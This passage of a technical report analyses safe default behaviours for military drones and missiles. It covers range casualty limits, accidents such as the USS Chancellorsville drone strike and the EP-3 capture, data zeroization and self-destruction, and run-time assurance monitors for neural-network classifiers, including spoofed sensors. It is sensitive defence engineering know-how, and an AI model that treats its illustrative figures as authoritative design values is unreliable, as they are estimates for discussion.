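| The same system, but one departure in 100 comes from a fault that also disables it | 0.0000055 | About 1/18 |
| The original system, but one termination in 50 scatters debris outside the range | 0.00004 | About 2/5 |

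The missile without a termination system exceeds the collective limit but may meet the individual one. If it could come down anywhere in 100 km², each of the 5,000 people living there would face a risk of one in ten million, well within the individual limit. The range needs both limits because a tiny risk to each person can add up across many people.

On these figures, the mission would still meet the collective limit if the termination system failed on one demand in five. The stricter requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands leaves a margin in case the other numbers are wrong. The Range Commanders Council warns that the 90% confidence bounds on a calculated launch risk can span several orders of magnitude. It asks ranges to work out the uncertainty whenever the estimated risk exceeds a third of the collective limit.

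The third row shows the effect of a shared fault. A termination system that draws power from the missile's own battery may fail along with the missile, even if it performed well on the test bench. One such fault in every 100 departures makes the risk 11 times greater.

The last row covers cases where termination comes too late or the wind carries the pieces too far, with a casualty area of 2,000 square metres. These cases now account for almost all the risk, so a more reliable termination system would barely help. Moving the range's limits inward would help more. The council therefore asks ranges to check that ending a flight doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk.

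### Limits for uncrewed aircraft

The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) sets its casualty limit per flight hour because drones may fly for many hours. If a range cannot contain the hazard, it should expect less than one casualty per million flight hours. A drone that crashes once in 10,000 hours, with a casualty area of 20 square metres, would cause one casualty in ten million hours over land with 50 people per square kilometre. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would cause one in 100,000 hours, which is ten times the limit. A range can therefore often meet the limit by choosing a route over less populated land.

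If a drone flies home after losing its link, the range has to verify that the return keeps it inside its assigned airspace. If the range relies on the return software as a safeguard, the programme must also provide evidence that someone has analysed the software's hazards. A separate termination system is one way to contain a drone, and a range may decide it does not need one.

### A drone hits USS Chancellorsville

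On 16 November 2013, the cruiser USS Chancellorsville was testing its Aegis combat system off Point Mugu, California. For the test, a control team ashore launched a 13-foot target drone straight at the ship. The drone hit the hull and punched a hole three to four feet wide near the room that houses the Aegis controls, according to The Aviationist's *Revenge of the Drones* (2013). Two sailors suffered minor burns. The U.S. Navy's *Chancellorsville Sailors Awarded Medals for Heroism and Bravery Following 2013 Drone Strike* (2015) records that five sailors received medals for fighting the resulting fire.

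The Navy's investigation found that equipment malfunctions were the main cause and that human error contributed, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*. The Malibu Times' *Cause of Drone Crash Determined* adds that almost everyone involved had thought it extremely unlikely that the drone would hit the ship, so they concentrated on targeting and data. Leaders at the range and on the ship both missed chances to prevent the accident. Repairs took about six months and cost more than $30 million. That cost alone makes the accident Catastrophic on the US Department of Defense's severity scale.

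The test lost the range's main advantage because the drone was heading for a place full of people. The crew also expected a drone to fly at them, so a malfunction may have looked like a normal run until very late. At 250 m/s, a drone covers the last 2.5 km in ten seconds.

Both teams would have had a clear moment to act if the ship had been set to treat the drone as a real attacker at a fixed distance, unless the range confirmed that it was turning away. This rule would also spoil some good test runs, but that matters little on a range, where the ship can try again the next day.

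### An airship without batteries

JLENS was a US Army system that used two tethered airships with radar to detect cruise missiles. On 28 October 2015, one airship broke loose from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland during an exercise. Because of a faulty sensor, the air pressure in the tail fins had not risen as the wind increased. The Hill's *Military blames mechanical failure for runaway blimp* reports that a fin sagged and a lightning-rod cable wrapped around it and tore it. The airship became unstable, and the extra drag snapped the tether.

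An automatic device should then have let out the gas and brought the airship down within two miles. It failed because nobody had installed its backup batteries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (2016). The airship dragged its cable 160 miles across Maryland and Pennsylvania and cut power to some 30,000 homes, according to Fortune's *Rampaging blimp will fly again* (2016).

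The programme had turned off the airship's transponder, which might have helped controllers follow it, on the FAA's instructions, according to the U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017). Investigators blamed the escape on a combination of design, human error and procedures, according to Defense News' *After blimp's wild ride, JLENS program will fly again, NORAD says* (2016).

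A trailing tether had caused damage before. In March 2002, a surveillance airship broke loose in Texas and drifted more than 300 miles, and its tether cut power in several counties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerostat accident report released* (2002).

An estimated failure rate of one in 1,000 for such a device holds only if crews fit the batteries. If they forget on one flight in 200, the device will fail at least five times as often as estimated, even if the hardware is perfect. A check before each flight therefore matters at least as much as a better device. For test drones, the Range Commanders Council lets ranges demand evidence that a safeguard can be monitored in flight or will be explicitly checked beforehand.

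### A drone boat that stopped

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. A second drone boat hit it while officials were trying to fix a software fault, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat striking a wave, riding up over the stalled boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course.

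The stationary boat was an obstacle to another boat approaching at speed. Many people would call a stationary boat safe, and this one might have been if it had been alone. If engineers had climbed aboard to fix the software, the collision could have killed them.

When a boat stalls, the others need to steer clear of it. The stalled boat can broadcast its position, but the fault that stopped it may also disable its radio, so the others need to detect it with their own sensors or receive a warning from the control station. Stopping every boat whenever one stalls would be easier to arrange and might be sensible on a test range, but in combat it would let an enemy halt the whole group by disabling one boat.

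### From the range to the field

Termination equipment uses space and weight that an operational missile may need for its warhead or fuel. An enemy might also be able to use it to destroy the missile by radio. A programme therefore has good reasons to remove or at least disable the equipment before combat.

Removing the flight termination system can reverse a missile's default response to losing radio signals. On the range, jamming that blocks every signal may end the flight of a missile with a fail-safe termination system within seconds. In combat, the same jamming may leave a missile without that system flying on to its target. A hundred range flights that ended correctly after signal loss would therefore be good evidence about the test missile but almost no evidence about the operational one.

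Terminating a flight also prevents testers from seeing what the vehicle would have done next. Suppose engineers cut a drone's command link on 40 flights. The drone returns correctly on 35, and the range terminates the other five because the drone is heading for the boundary. It might have turned back by itself on some of those five. If the programme excludes them as "range terminations", it can claim 35 returns out of 35, but it should report 35 confirmed returns out of 40.

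Passing the range's own review doesn't show that a drone's safe state will be safe in war either. The Range Commanders Council wrote its drone criteria to help a commander answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?" They apply mainly to experimental vehicles, and the council did not intend them for aircraft that already have an airworthiness certificate. A drone that flies home inside its assigned airspace meets the requirement even if it has never flown past a friendly missile battery. Ranges also monitor for radio interference, so a drone may do most of its flying with much less interference than it will meet in a war.

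Other test evidence applies well to the armed version of the missile. If the test and armed versions have the same engine, steering and flight software, how often these parts fail on the range is a reasonable guide to how often they will fail elsewhere. Replacing test equipment with a warhead changes the weight and balance, so engineers still need to check that the missile flies the same way.

In the casualty estimate, 0.02 can therefore serve as the minimum chance of going astray, since combat adds the risks of jamming and damage. The other three numbers have to change. Without a termination system, $f$ is 1. With a live warhead, the casualty area might be 5,000 square metres, and the missile might stray over land with 500 people per square kilometre. The expected casualties are then 0.05 per launch, 100,000 times the figure for the test range. A commander may well accept that risk to stop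 an attack, but cannot use the test range's estimate to justify it.

A programme can get better evidence by flying the operational software with its operational settings while a separate termination system is on standby. The range should set the termination limits as far out as is safe, so that the drone or missile has time to complete its default behaviour. Engineers should also fly the operational hardware without termination equipment wherever the range is large enough to contain it.

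Somebody must then check the settings on each missile, because an operational missile with the fail-safe function left on may destroy itself when an enemy jams it, and a test missile with it left off may fly out of the test range.

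## Protecting captured systems

A drone that crashes on a test range stays where it fell until a disposal team collects it, but in a war the enemy may get there first. A drone that has landed in an empty field with its motor off and its weapons safe may endanger nobody nearby, yet its owners may find that state unacceptable if an enemy patrol is ten minutes away.

How much a capture matters depends on what is aboard. In December 2016 China seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea and at first refused to return it. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), the Pentagon described the drone as a research vessel, so the seizure did not put secret military technology at risk.

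The US Department of Defense gives three reasons for wanting an uncrewed system back: its cost, the sensitive information in it, and the possibility that whoever captures it will use it. Because an enemy captures a drone on purpose, the mishap process can miss all of these concerns, as it missed the undefended patrol. Programmes mostly deal with capture through separate security plans, so the engineers who protect a drone's secrets may not be the ones who assess its dangers.

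### What an enemy can take

| Part | What an enemy could gain | What the owner can do after the capture |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic keys | Read messages or pass as a friend | Replace the keys everywhere |
| Mission data | Learn routes, bases and targets | Change the plans, if there is time |
| Sensors | Learn what they can detect and how to hide from them | Very little until a new sensor is ready |
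| Software | Learn how the drone navigates and what it does when jammed | Issue a new version |
| Trained model weights (the numbers a neural network learns from data) | Run a copy of the target classifier and test decoys against it | Retrain the model |
| Explosive payload | Reuse it as a weapon | Warn people, or destroy it where it lies |

Keys are usually the easiest of these losses to repair. A programme can give each drone its own keys and have them expire after a day. But every drone of one type probably carries the same software and weights, so one intact capture can expose the whole fleet. Retraining the classifier may not fully solve this, because a new model trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes.

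Erasing data can protect everything in the table except the sensors and the explosive.

### Anti-tamper, zeroization and destruction

Anti-tamper measures stop or slow an adversary's efforts to learn from captured equipment. The governing US policy is Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2020), lists the December 2020 version as active and most current.

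The directive protects "critical program information", roughly the parts of a system that give US forces a technical advantage. It requires anti-tamper measures only "when warranted", which programmes decide based on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. A drone that often comes down beyond the front line is much more exposed than a missile in a guarded depot. The policy also covers weapons the United States sells abroad.

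Each military service must have people outside the programme evaluate the protection, and the National Security Agency (NSA) confirms that the cryptography is equally strong. The Department of Defense includes delay in its definition of anti-tamper, so a measure can succeed even if the enemy eventually defeats it. A two-year delay is very useful if a new sensor is due in 18 months. The directive doesn't cover danger to people near a protected system, so programmes have to rely on their safety work for that.

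Zeroization erases keys and other sensitive data so that nobody can recover them. The US standard for equipment that encrypts sensitive but unclassified information is FIPS 140-3, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). According to NIST's page *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the standard takes its requirements from an international one, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) has since replaced the 2012 edition and has its own clause on zeroization, but NIST's page still cited the older edition in November 2025.

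NIST's glossary defines *zeroization* as destroying a key or secret data so that "no information about its value can be recovered". It also lists an older definition from FIPS 140-2, which describes a method of erasing data by altering or deleting the contents of the storage to prevent recovery. A tester can confirm that a drone has run its erase routine, but to show that the drone meets the newer definition, a competent person must try to recover the data and fail.

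Zeroization can be very quick. If the drone encrypts its stored maps, recordings and model weights, erasing one short key makes all of them unreadable. This does not protect unencrypted data, and it leaves the hardware intact for the enemy to study.

Of the three responses, only physical destruction can deal with the sensors and the explosive, but it is also the only one that can easily kill somebody.

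### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The fighter's pilot died. Lieutenant Shane Osborn regained control of the damaged EP-3E and landed it at a Chinese air base. All 24 people aboard survived.

Three months later, investigators from the Navy and the NSA completed a 117-page review, which The Intercept obtained from Edward Snowden's documents. They concluded that the crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, enough to destroy or throw out everything sensitive. A crew member estimated that they had only about 20 usable minutes, because they started this work only when Osborn decided to land.

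The crew had no shredder, so they tore up papers by hand and scattered the pieces. The fire axe was too blunt and its handle too short. They dropped laptops, stamped on them and bent them over a chair. One man hit equipment with a heavy metal case until the case burst open and spilled its contents. It was probably the case that held cryptographic keys. Only one person aboard had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. According to the investigators, the compromise happened mainly because the crew lacked this training and had "no readily available means or standard procedures for timely destruction".

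The crew also smashed the wrong parts of the signal-collection equipment, breaking the screens and controls but leaving the tuners and processors, which mattered most. They threw some keys, codebooks and two laptops out of a hatch, but 16 keys and several other computers stayed aboard. They did zero the memory of the encryption devices they left behind. The investigators re-enacted the crew's methods to find out what the Chinese could have recovered, and judged the treatment of the laptops inadequate.

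A few days after the landing, before anyone outside China knew what the crew had managed to do, the defence analyst John Pike told the Chicago Tribune that tapes and hard drives had to be 90% of the aircraft's value, "assuming they erased" them (Worthington, 2001, *Benefits to China Downplayed*). Investigators later found that this assumption was wrong. All the data and software on the two most sensitive computers were compromised, and the crew had left a tape with 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications in both encrypted and decrypted form.

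China released the crew after 11 days but returned the aircraft only in pieces. The Chinese had meanwhile stripped it of classified material and equipment, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*.

The aircraft didn't need to carry nearly a month's worth of keys for use after the flight, or personal details of several dozen intelligence staff who weren't aboard. Leaving these at base would have protected them better than trying to destroy them on board. The crew also had no complete inventory, so they couldn't check what was left to destroy, and the investigators had to rely on the crew's memories.

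The military replaced that day's keys within 15 hours. But one key for authenticating GPS data had 250,000 users around the world, and replacing it took almost two weeks. Losing a drone that carries such a widely shared key can leave the key exposed for a long time, even if the drone's owners know about the loss at once.

The investigators rated the overall damage medium to low but cautioned that they had no full inventory. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that in 2008 the United States had discovered much greater losses, but The Intercept notes that he did not explain why anyone connected them to the EP-3.

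Critics said Osborn should have ditched the aircraft at sea or flown somewhere other than China. He replied that ditching would have killed everyone aboard, and the investigators praised him for saving the crew. If losing the secrets did only medium to low damage, saving 24 lives was far more important. The argument for ditching is much stronger for a drone, because it has no crew.

### Erasing too early or too late

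A drone has nobody aboard to decide when to start erasing data, so its designers have to choose a trigger. None of the obvious triggers is a reliable sign of capture. A lost link may come back after two seconds, a drone that lands away from base may be in friendly territory, and whoever opens the casing may be from the drone's own recovery crew. The US Department of Defense wants uncrewed systems to detect tampering with critical parts such as the engine, battery housing and weapons, but in one of its examples the anti-tamper response is off during maintenance so that it cannot release a weapon on the technicians.

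If a drone erases its data too late, the enemy gets the data. Erasing too early may cause operators to lose a drone whose fault they could have fixed, because the drone may need its keys to regain the link and its software to fly.

The expected-loss rule from air defence works here too. Let $p$ be the probability that the enemy reaches the drone before its owners do, $R$ the cost of erasing it needlessly, and $V$ the loss if the enemy captures it with the data readable. If erasing always works, it has the lower expected loss when

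$$p > \frac{R}{R+V}$$

The figures below are illustrative.

| Action | $R$ | $V$ | Act if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys after landing | $1,000 to reload them | $200,000 | 0.5% |
| Erase the same keys in flight | $5 million, if the drone can't get home without them | $200,000 | 96% |
| Erase the recordings and fault records after landing | $50,000 in lost evidence | $200,000 | 20% |
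| Destroy the vehicle after landing | $5 million | $5 million | 50% |

After landing, the drone should erase its keys on the slightest suspicion. In flight, it should keep them unless capture is almost certain, as when its engine has failed a hundred kilometres behind enemy lines. If a programme instead specifies "erase the keys on loss of link", it may lose many more drones by erasing their keys in flight than it loses to the enemy.

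Erasing identification keys early can also get the drone shot down by its own side. Without the keys, it cannot answer an IFF challenge, so it looks to a friendly battery much as the Tornado did in 2003, even if its radio and navigation still work.

Fault records are harder to handle, because investigators may need them to prevent another accident. The Navy was able to modify the software of its Fire Scout helicopter after the 2010 flight towards Washington partly because the vehicle came back. The US Department of Defense also suggests keeping information such as the last known state and configuration, so that the vehicle and its controller can recover from a serious failure. To keep its fault record secret, a drone could encrypt it with a public key whose private counterpart stays at base. Neither the drone nor whoever captures it could then read the encrypted record, but investigators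 could use the private key to read it if they recovered the wreckage.

### Destroying the vehicle

The thresholds don't account for the people around the drone. A charge that goes off ten minutes after landing may kill an enemy soldier, a friendly recovery crew or a child who has come to look. If it fails to go off, the clearance team has the same problem as with a scattered mine that has failed to self-destruct.

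A US Department of Defense guide advises designers to alert the operator before a system destroys itself, and to let the operator override the self-destruction. Under the guide, self-destruction should also leave no unexploded ordnance and cause no collateral damage "to other UxSs", which covers only other uncrewed systems. The guide addresses human injury elsewhere, but a contractor could follow this advice as written and still use a charge that kills a bystander, so a requirement should explicitly name civilians and recovery crews.

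The advice to warn the operator depends on a working link, which a drone in danger of capture has often lost. If a warning gets no answer, the operator may have agreed, may be trying to object, or may never have received it. A drone that takes silence as consent to self-destruct could explode after any radio failure, but if it takes silence as refusal, an enemy can keep it intact by jamming the link.

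Refusing to self-destruct is the better default, provided zeroization works without a link. The enemy then gets an airframe and some sensors, but not the keys, recordings or weights. Self-destruction before anybody reaches the drone may be justified if the sensor is exceptionally valuable and the drone is certain to come down in water or on ground that planners know to be empty.

A charge that goes off when somebody touches the drone also raises a legal problem. Amended Protocol II, the treaty that limits how long scattered mines may stay active, also restricts booby-traps. It defines them as devices designed to kill or injure that work unexpectedly when a person disturbs an apparently harmless object. If the designers expect the charge to injure whoever opens the casing, they will have trouble explaining why it is not a booby-trap, even if they intend only to protect a circuit board.

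### The RQ-170 and the V2U

In December 2011 Iran displayed a US RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone that had been operating from Afghanistan. The airframe looked largely intact. The United States acknowledged that it had lost a drone, and President Obama asked for it back, but Iran refused.

How Iran got the drone is disputed, and no public evidence settles the question. Iran says its specialists took control of the drone and brought it down, and an Iranian engineer described feeding it false satellite signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its own base. US officials blamed a malfunction. The airframe could have survived intact through either a controlled landing under false signals or a gentle descent after a fault.

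What Iran learned is also uncertain. It later broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory, and it displayed aircraft that it said were copies of the drone. Anyone who has the airframe can copy its shape, so the copies don't prove that Iran could read the software. The video, if genuine, would be better evidence that some data had survived.

Even if Iran's account is false, designers should prepare for what it describes. A drone that erases its keys after landing anywhere except its base would keep them if false signals made it calculate its position as the base. It is safer for the drone to erase its keys unless it receives a coded reply from a recovery crew within a few minutes of landing, because an enemy can fake a position more easily than a reply that depends on a secret key.

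The war in Ukraine has made the examination of captured weapons routine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined Russia's V2U strike drone and published a description of its components, including a commercial Nvidia computing module. Hiding the module would have achieved little, because anyone can buy one. The software and trained model set such a drone apart, and a manufacturer can protect both with encryption. For a cheap one-way drone, encryption is usually a better use of money and weight than a separate destruct charge.

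### Return first, then erase

Protection has to start before take-off, with a short inventory and only the keys that the mission needs. If the drone loses its link, returning should generally take priority over erasing data. The drone needs its navigation software and identification keys all the way home, but it may not need its target list or old recordings. It can erase those as soon as it turns back, and it loses almost nothing by doing so.

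If it lands where a friendly crew answers its challenge, it should keep everything else and make its weapons safe. If nobody answers, it should try to send its position and a fault report, then erase the remaining keys. The EP-3's crew followed the same sequence when they radioed that they had landed, then zeroed the radio's encryption device and left the aircraft. If they had erased the key before reporting, they could not have sent that message securely.

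Sometimes the drone will crash before it can do any of this. It should therefore erase its keys while still in the air, once it can no longer reach a friendly recovery point, even by gliding, and no longer needs the keys to steer away from people. Erasing them requires a small reserve of power but no communications link.

Destruction should come last, and normally only on an operator's order after somebody has looked at the site. If nobody can look, the drone should stay erased and not detonate. A commander who wants the airframe destroyed can send a team or another aircraft later to check whether anyone is near it first.

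## Default behaviours for learned components

A drone's computer can detect a lost link, a failed engine or a landing away from base. But a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data, can fail without any such sign. A neural network that labels a farm vehicle as a tank has no broken part, and its self-tests will pass. Engineers therefore have to put the default behaviour in a monitor outside the learned component, with a response they chose beforehand.

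### Confident and wrong

A typical classifier converts its raw scores $z_i$ into confidences that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier trained only on tanks, trucks and buses is given an image of a combine harvester. If the raw scores are 5 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, the classifier reports a tank with 98% confidence. The formula that converts scores into confidences divides 100% among the three categories, so it leaves no room for "none of these". Engineers can add a category for unknown objects, but they have to train it on examples, and a war will always involve objects missing from those examples.

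The US Department of Defense suggests giving a learned model "confidence boundaries". The system rejects any prediction outside them and passes the decision to a person. This catches mistakes made with low confidence, but the harvester would pass a 90% cut-off. The method also requires a working link and somebody ready to take over. *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021), a summary of research at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reported that a major cause of autopilot accidents in aircraft and cars was the automation handing control back to people who didn't know what was going on. Their manual skills also tend to fade from lack of practice. Berzins recommended early warnings of unusual conditions, but listed as an open question how an AI system could produce them outside its training data.

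An enemy can also craft inputs that make a network give the wrong answer with high confidence. Berzins found no viable published defence against this.

*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a poster from the same school (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), includes "safe fail" among four strategies for learned decision aids, with human overrides and self-diagnosis by the AI as methods. Self-diagnosis is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it is most needed, because a system that has never encountered a harvester may not detect that the harvester is unfamiliar. An outside check can compare the drone's position with the area the operator approved, or the elapsed time with a limit, without identifying the vehicle. Engineers can verify such comparisons thoroughly.

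### How run-time assurance works

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor can take control from a complex function and hand it to a verified backup. The backup can be much less capable than the function it replaces because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to maintain or recover safety.

The standards body ASTM International describes the design in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). This edition, F3269-21, replaced the 2017 one that the Department of Defense cites in its guide, and ASTM lists it as active. ASTM wrote it mainly for civil uncrewed aircraft. For a drone that a neural network steers low over hills, the steps are as follows:

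1. The network proposes a steering command. ASTM calls the network a "complex function", a term that covers anything its makers did not develop to accepted aviation assurance practices.
2. An input manager checks the data that the monitor will use. It discards impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether independent measurements agree.
3. A safety monitor compares the drone's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which lies some way inside the limits that the drone must never cross.
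4. If the drone crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the network and connects a recovery function, such as a basic autopilot that climbs.
5. When the network's commands become acceptable again, the monitor may hand control back.

The gap between the threshold and the limit must allow for delay. Suppose the drone must stay at least 100 metres above the ground and is descending at 10 metres per second. If the monitor and switch take one second and the drone sinks another 25 metres before it starts to climb, the threshold must be at least 135 metres. While the drone stays between 100 and 135 metres, the recovery function is working, even if it never gets the drone any higher. If the drone drops below 100 metres, the run-time assurance system has failed.

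The monitor needs a separate rule for handing control back to the network. If it did so as soon as the drone rose above 135 metres, a faulty network could push the drone down again, and control might switch back and forth many times a minute. ASTM calls this "chattering" and advises designers to prevent it. They might require a height of 200 metres and ten seconds of steady flight before the network regains control. A function that fires weapons should also need a new authorisation, because the old one may have gone out of date while the backup was in control.

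The Department of Defense uses a broader term, "deterministic checkpoint", for a point where a person or verified software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and decides whether to allow it. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it much easier to test than a network whose output may vary. A checkpoint can limit how long a function runs, where it operates and how sharply it manoeuvres the vehicle. Fornoff describes a procedure in which whoever assigns a task sets its bounds and then checks the resulting plan against them, or bounding software checks the plan when nobody is supervising.

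If an operator allows a search of ten square kilometres for 20 minutes, the checkpoint can reject a plan that would take the drone into the next valley. Simple limits like these restrict where and when a recognition error can cause harm, but the checkpoint can't detect or correct the error if the drone picks the wrong truck within the search area.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters is the best-known success of this approach. ASTM also uses a ground-collision system as an example. In a crewed aircraft, the unassured function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft up, and the pilot regains control once the flight path is clear of terrain.

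Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots, so the manufacturer may have counted one more incident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system made its first save by pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the system finished recovering an F-22 about 2,600 feet above the ground.

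Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were representative, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 560 would fail. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but it doesn't show how often the system would fail to detect an approaching hillside.

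Needless pull-ups also matter, because a pilot who finds them a nuisance may want the system switched off. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, written for the FAA, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) studied a version for light aircraft. They want regulators to ensure that unsafe behaviour is very unlikely and nuisance activations are limited. Their experimental system had few nuisance activations in 53 flights, but these totalled only 61 hours. A fault that occurs on average once in a thousand hours would have had only a 6% chance of appearing in that time.

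Pulling up works well as a default because the sky just above a diving aircraft is usually empty. The ground doesn't move and isn't an adversary, so a good terrain map stays accurate for years. The manoeuvre lasts a few seconds, doesn't depend on knowing who is friendly, and returns control to the pilot. When the trigger is correct, failing to pull up would almost certainly lead to a crash.

No default for a weapon has all these advantages. If a battery holds fire because its classifier has tripped the monitor, it may fail to shoot down a real missile. Even a pull-up has drawbacks in combat, since it interrupted the strafing run and a climbing aircraft may be easier for an enemy to see. Those drawbacks are acceptable because the aircraft could not have finished the attack if it had crashed.

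### Without a safe recovery action

ASTM's definition of coverage shows where the guarantee ends. Engineers work out the set of conditions $D_{RF}$ in which at least one recovery function keeps the system safe, and the set $D_M$ in which at least one monitor detects misbehaviour. Run-time assurance covers only the conditions that are in both:

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M$$

Run-time assurance covers a drone with height to spare if its backup autopilot can climb and its monitor can measure height. An air-defence battery may instead face approaching missiles with an airliner nearby. If holding fire lets a missile through and firing may hit the airliner, neither is a safe recovery action, much as there may be no state from which a defender can guarantee safety. The battery is then outside $D_{RF}$, however good its monitor is. ASTM requires designers to use run-time assurance only within its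 coverage. They could still fit a monitor to the battery, and might well be right to, but they couldn't claim that it keeps the battery safe.

A recovery action can also protect the machine but spoil its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters mostly prevent events such as collisions. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A drone needs a similar check, because a long detour around a storm could use up the fuel it needs to get home. For an armed drone, engineers would have to take care that keeping the mission feasible doesn't become a reason to continue an attack that should stop.

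### Deceived monitors

A monitor is only as reliable as its measurements. If false satellite signals shift a drone's calculated position by 40 km, the network will steer by the wrong position, and a monitor that uses the same receiver will still register the drone as inside its approved area. The backup autopilot may also fly to the wrong place.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint about mobile-phone networks, works out how much independent information a monitor needs. If an attacker can falsify up to $q$ measurements, the monitor must still be able to determine the quantity that matters for safety after losing any $2q$ of them. A drone whose position sources are each good enough alone therefore needs three to tolerate one false source. With two, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong.

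Al-Eryani also calculated the limits for a model network. The monitor could tolerate two falsified measurements, or six when three measurements came from sources the attacker could not influence. This suggests that a few protected sensors help more than many exposed ones. However, an error of a fraction of a percent in the model could change the calculated limit by a factor of three. A programme should therefore be wary of quoting such a number for a drone, which has different sensors and a more determined enemy.

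Encryption doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker may not need to falsify anything. In Al-Eryani's example, a phone creates a real disturbance in the network and reports it accurately. Similarly, a hot decoy gives a heat sensor a correct reading.

The monitor can be more cautious and trip whenever an unsafe condition could explain its data. It will then miss fewer dangers, but an enemy who can push the readings close to the threshold can trip it at will. If the default is to hold fire, the enemy can choose when the weapon stops firing.

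### False trips

Monitors also trip when nothing is wrong. If a monitor trips falsely in 1% of flight hours, the probability of at least one false trip in a ten-hour mission is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or 9.6%. Suppose the learned component really fails in 0.1% of hours and the monitor catches 95% of those failures. Over 10,000 hours, or a thousand such missions, there are ten real failures. The monitor catches 9.5 of them on average and also trips falsely about 100 times, so only about one trip in twelve is real.

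| False trips | Ten-hour missions with at least one | False trips in 10,000 hours | Real failures caught | Trips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of hours | 9.6% | 100 | 9.5 | About 1 in 12 |
| In 0.1% of hours | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | About half |
| In 0.01% of hours | 0.1% | 1 | 9.5 | About 9 in 10 |

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its trips are false. With the figures in the top row, it is worthwhile if catching a real failure prevents more than about 10.5 times the harm that a false trip causes. Auto GCAS could easily meet that test, because a needless pull-up wastes a few seconds, while a crash destroys an aircraft and often takes a life. A monitor that sends a strike drone home might meet it too, but one that silences the last gun protecting a ship could fail it badly, since a false trip at the wrong moment may lead to as many deaths as the failure it guards against.

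The proportion of real to false alarms changes in war. Berzins points out that risk analysis usually assumes a fixed probability, although hostile action is far more likely during a conflict. If jamming and unfamiliar targets raise real failures from 0.1% to 1% of hours, the same monitor catches 95 failures for every 100 false trips. An operator who learned in peacetime to dismiss the alarm would then be wrong about half the time.

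Requiring two monitors to agree before the system responds can reduce false responses. If each monitor trips falsely in 1% of hours, and the two are independent, false responses fall to about one in 10,000 hours. But if each catches 95% of real failures, the pair catches only about 90%, so missed failures nearly double. This is worthwhile where a false response would do serious harm. Two monitors that use the same camera will probably both trip when the sun shines into it, so the second does very little to prevent false responses in that case.

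Catching a failure doesn't guarantee that the recovery will work. If the monitor catches 95% of failures and the recovery function succeeds in 80% of those cases, the system prevents only 76% of the harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that tests report recovery success alongside false alarms, delay, safety margins and how often the machine completes its task. The paper also warns against giving one "safety" label to different kinds of evidence. It cites tests of a filter over learned components on a radio-controlled car under previously unseen disturbances. The tests are useful evidence about control under disturbance, but the paper notes that using these designs elsewhere requires separate evidence that the observations are trustworthy and the response is fast enough for the hazard.

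### Recognition, navigation and engagement

A single default for the whole drone would leave much of what still works unused. A drone whose classifier has failed can usually fly home, and a drone that has lost track of its position may still be able to recognise a vehicle. ASTM's standard allows several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft, provided they don't compete to control the same output.

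| Function that trips its monitor | Possible default | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Label the object "unknown" and stop proposing targets | Somebody else may be allowed to fire at unknown objects |
| Navigation | Switch to a simple autopilot and a stored recovery point | The autopilot may use the same false position |
| Engagement | Cancel pending fire commands and allow no new ones | An attack may get through |

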